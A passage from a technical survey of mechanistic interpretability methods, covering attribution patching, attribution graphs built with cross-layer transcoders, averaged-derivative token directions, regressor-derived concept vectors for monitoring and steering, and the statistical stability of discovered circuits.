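the size of the correction relative to the estimate. For the softmax above it is about 6, which rightly signals that the estimate is worthless. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89 percent of those with errors above 50 percent, but only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large. The score is therefore more useful for choosing what to recompute than for discarding results. On GPT-2, correcting only the components with scores above 0.1 achieved 97 percent of the improvement at 28 percent of the cost.

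Attribution patching ranked attention heads more accurately than it estimated the sizes of their effects. It found 19 of the 20 most important heads for the names task in GPT-2. It ranked the head with the 7th-largest true effect 27th, because it underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4. The second-order correction moved this head up to 12th.

For larger searches, researchers often use a cheaper form of Integrated Gradients that scores all components at once. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, it averages the gradients at points between the two inputs, so all the activations change together. This can create an error where attribution patching has none. Take $M=ab$, where both activations are 0 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. Patching $a$ alone has no effect, because $b$ is still 0, and attribution patching correctly gives 0. Along the path between the inputs,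 however, the slope with respect to $a$ averages 0.5, so the cheaper method gives $a$ an effect of 0.5. (Relevance patching, which the same paper describes, needs only one backward pass but replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer.)

### Attribution graphs

A different way to avoid linearisation error is to study a model whose relevant parts are linear. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, construct one for each prompt. They work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the blocks of neurons in the original model using a few active "features" at a time. People can label many of these features, for example as "say a sport". For a given prompt, they then hold three things fixed at their values in the original run:

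- the attention weights
- the denominators that the model uses to normalise its activations
- the errors that the transcoder makes in imitating the original neurons

Each feature now receives an input $h_t$ that is linear in the activations $a_s$ of earlier features. The attribution graph has an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ with weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s}.$$

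The derivative measures only direct effects, with other features held fixed. If $h_t=0.5a_1+2a_2$, with $a_1=4$ and $a_2=1$, both edges have weight 2 and together account for the whole input of 4. Unlike in attribution patching, the derivative is the same for small and large changes, so it is exact within the frozen model.

Attribution patching holds the derivative fixed, and an attribution graph holds the attention weights fixed, so both can miss large effects. When a change moves the input to a softmax from 6 to $-6$, attribution patching estimates an effect of $-0.030$ instead of $-0.995$, and an attribution graph shows no effect. The graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended to that token. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect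 that its main effect is on attention.

The transcoder may also produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the original model's. In an 18-layer test model, substituting the largest transcoder for the neurons preserved the most likely next token on 50 percent of test prompts. Adding the errors back for a particular prompt makes the outputs match exactly by construction, so this match is not evidence that the mechanisms agree.

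For this reason Ameisen and colleagues test the graphs by intervening in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size. Reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 but left the tens digit intact, as expected if the two paths are separate. Across many pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature. This is good evidence that the graphs identify real connections, though a correlation does not show that the edge weights are the right size.

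One layer after an intervention, the changes in the frozen model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew considerably over later layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones. The intervention experiments on particular prompts also kept the attention weights fixed, so they could not detect errors caused by freezing attention.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a public version for open-weight models. The library computes the graphs and lets users run such checks themselves by setting features to chosen values.

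### Average derivatives across prompts

An attribution graph concerns one prompt, but researchers can also average derivatives over many. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this to find directions in a model's activations that tend to make it produce particular words. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the vector of activations after layer $\ell$ at position $t$. The method computes

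$$J_\ell=E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

averaging over 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores gives one direction per token. The paper's "J-space" consists of the activations that a small number of these directions, typically at most 25, can form with non-negative weights.

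The estimand is clear, and it is easier to estimate than those in the earlier sections because the derivatives of the fixed model are exact, so the only statistical error comes from the choice of prompts. If an entry of $J_\ell$ varies from prompt to prompt with standard deviation $s$, its average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of about $0.03s$. But effects that differ in sign between contexts can cancel in this signed average.

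In the paper, the researchers test the directions by swapping an activation's components along two of them. A model asked to think of a sport and name it answered "Soccer". After they swapped the components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, it answered "Rugby". Over many such trials, the new word was among the model's five most likely outputs 88 percent of the time.

The researchers also split vectors that represent whole concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The inside part made up only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder at the same magnitude. The average derivatives therefore predict the effects of quite large changes here. In roughly the first third of the layers, the words the method returns are mostly uninterpretable, and it has no direction for a concept that needs more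 than one token.

### Directions from a regressor fitted to activations

The methods so far differentiate the language model itself. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* instead fits regressors, usually recursive feature machines, to the model's activations. The researchers label prompts by whether they contain a concept, record the activations at every layer, and fit one regressor per layer to predict the label. The leading eigenvectors of each regressor's averaged gradient outer product serve as concept vectors. To monitor the model, they project new activations onto these vectors and combine the results from all layers into one prediction. To steer it, they add a concept vector to the activations.

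Later papers use the same method. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses only the leading eigenvector. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) treats the recursive feature machine as one of five ways to find a direction, alongside simpler ones such as the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so that paper chooses it by correlation.

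Here the estimation theorems apply more directly, because the regressor estimates an unknown function, the probability of the label given the activations. They also suggest that a few hundred prompts would mostly reveal linear effects, since with 4,096 activation entries, the threshold of $d^{1.5}$ from the section on many inputs is about 260,000 labelled prompts. That threshold assumes independent inputs, and the correlations among real activations could lower it considerably. If the activations with and without the concept form two separate clusters, as in the two-interval example of Rosasco and colleagues, the fitted slopes depend on how the kernel extends the fit across the gap between them.

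A predictor's gradient can be a good direction for monitoring a concept without being a good one for steering the model. Suppose the label is the concept's strength $c$, a continuous variable, and one activation equals $c+u$ while another equals $u$, where $u$ varies independently of $c$. The best predictor subtracts the second activation from the first, which removes $u$ and recovers $c$ exactly, so its gradient points along $(1,-1)$. Adding this direction to the activations also lowers the second one, which later layers may use for something else. The difference in average activations between prompts with high and low $c$ points along $(1,0)$, so adding it leaves the second activation unchanged. Only an intervention in the language model can show which direction steers it better.

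### Where consistency matters

An analyst who claims that an attention head raises the probability of "Spain" on one prompt needs an accurate calculation and a step of the right size. She can check the claim by fully replacing the head's output. The claim does not depend on consistency in the sense of the earlier sections, because she is not estimating an unknown regression function.

To estimate how much the word "not" changes the probability of the next word in real text, a researcher can compare the model's predictions for the sentence with and without it. The predictions must be accurate for both versions, but as with Integrated Gradients for a single input, the gradients need not converge. Training on ordinary text doesn't ensure accurate predictions for a sentence full of padding tokens.

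A claim about all prompts of a certain kind also involves sampling error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured it for the connections between components in GPT-2. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was typically about half the mean, while for attribution patching it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces the error. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10 percent of the mean.

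Selecting a circuit, the set of connections that supposedly produces a behaviour, is less stable because a small change in a score can move a connection across the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and measured the overlap between pairs of circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, and was about 0.8 when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

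The choice of method mattered even more. In a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, they tried seven settings on a task that requires naming a later year than the one in the prompt. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 or 20 percent of inputs, so they were about equally good. Yet their overlap with a typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. Someone who reported only one of them would give a false impression of certainty about which connections matter. (On the names task, all seven circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of inputs, so instability there may partly reflect circuits that do not work.)

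These experiments kept the trained models fixed. A retrained model could differ much more. Checking whether it has the same circuit requires a way to match its components to the original's, because the neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing the outputs. Token scores don't require this matching, because both models read the same words, but they could still disagree, as the saliency maps of Choi and Farnia's separately trained image classifiers did.
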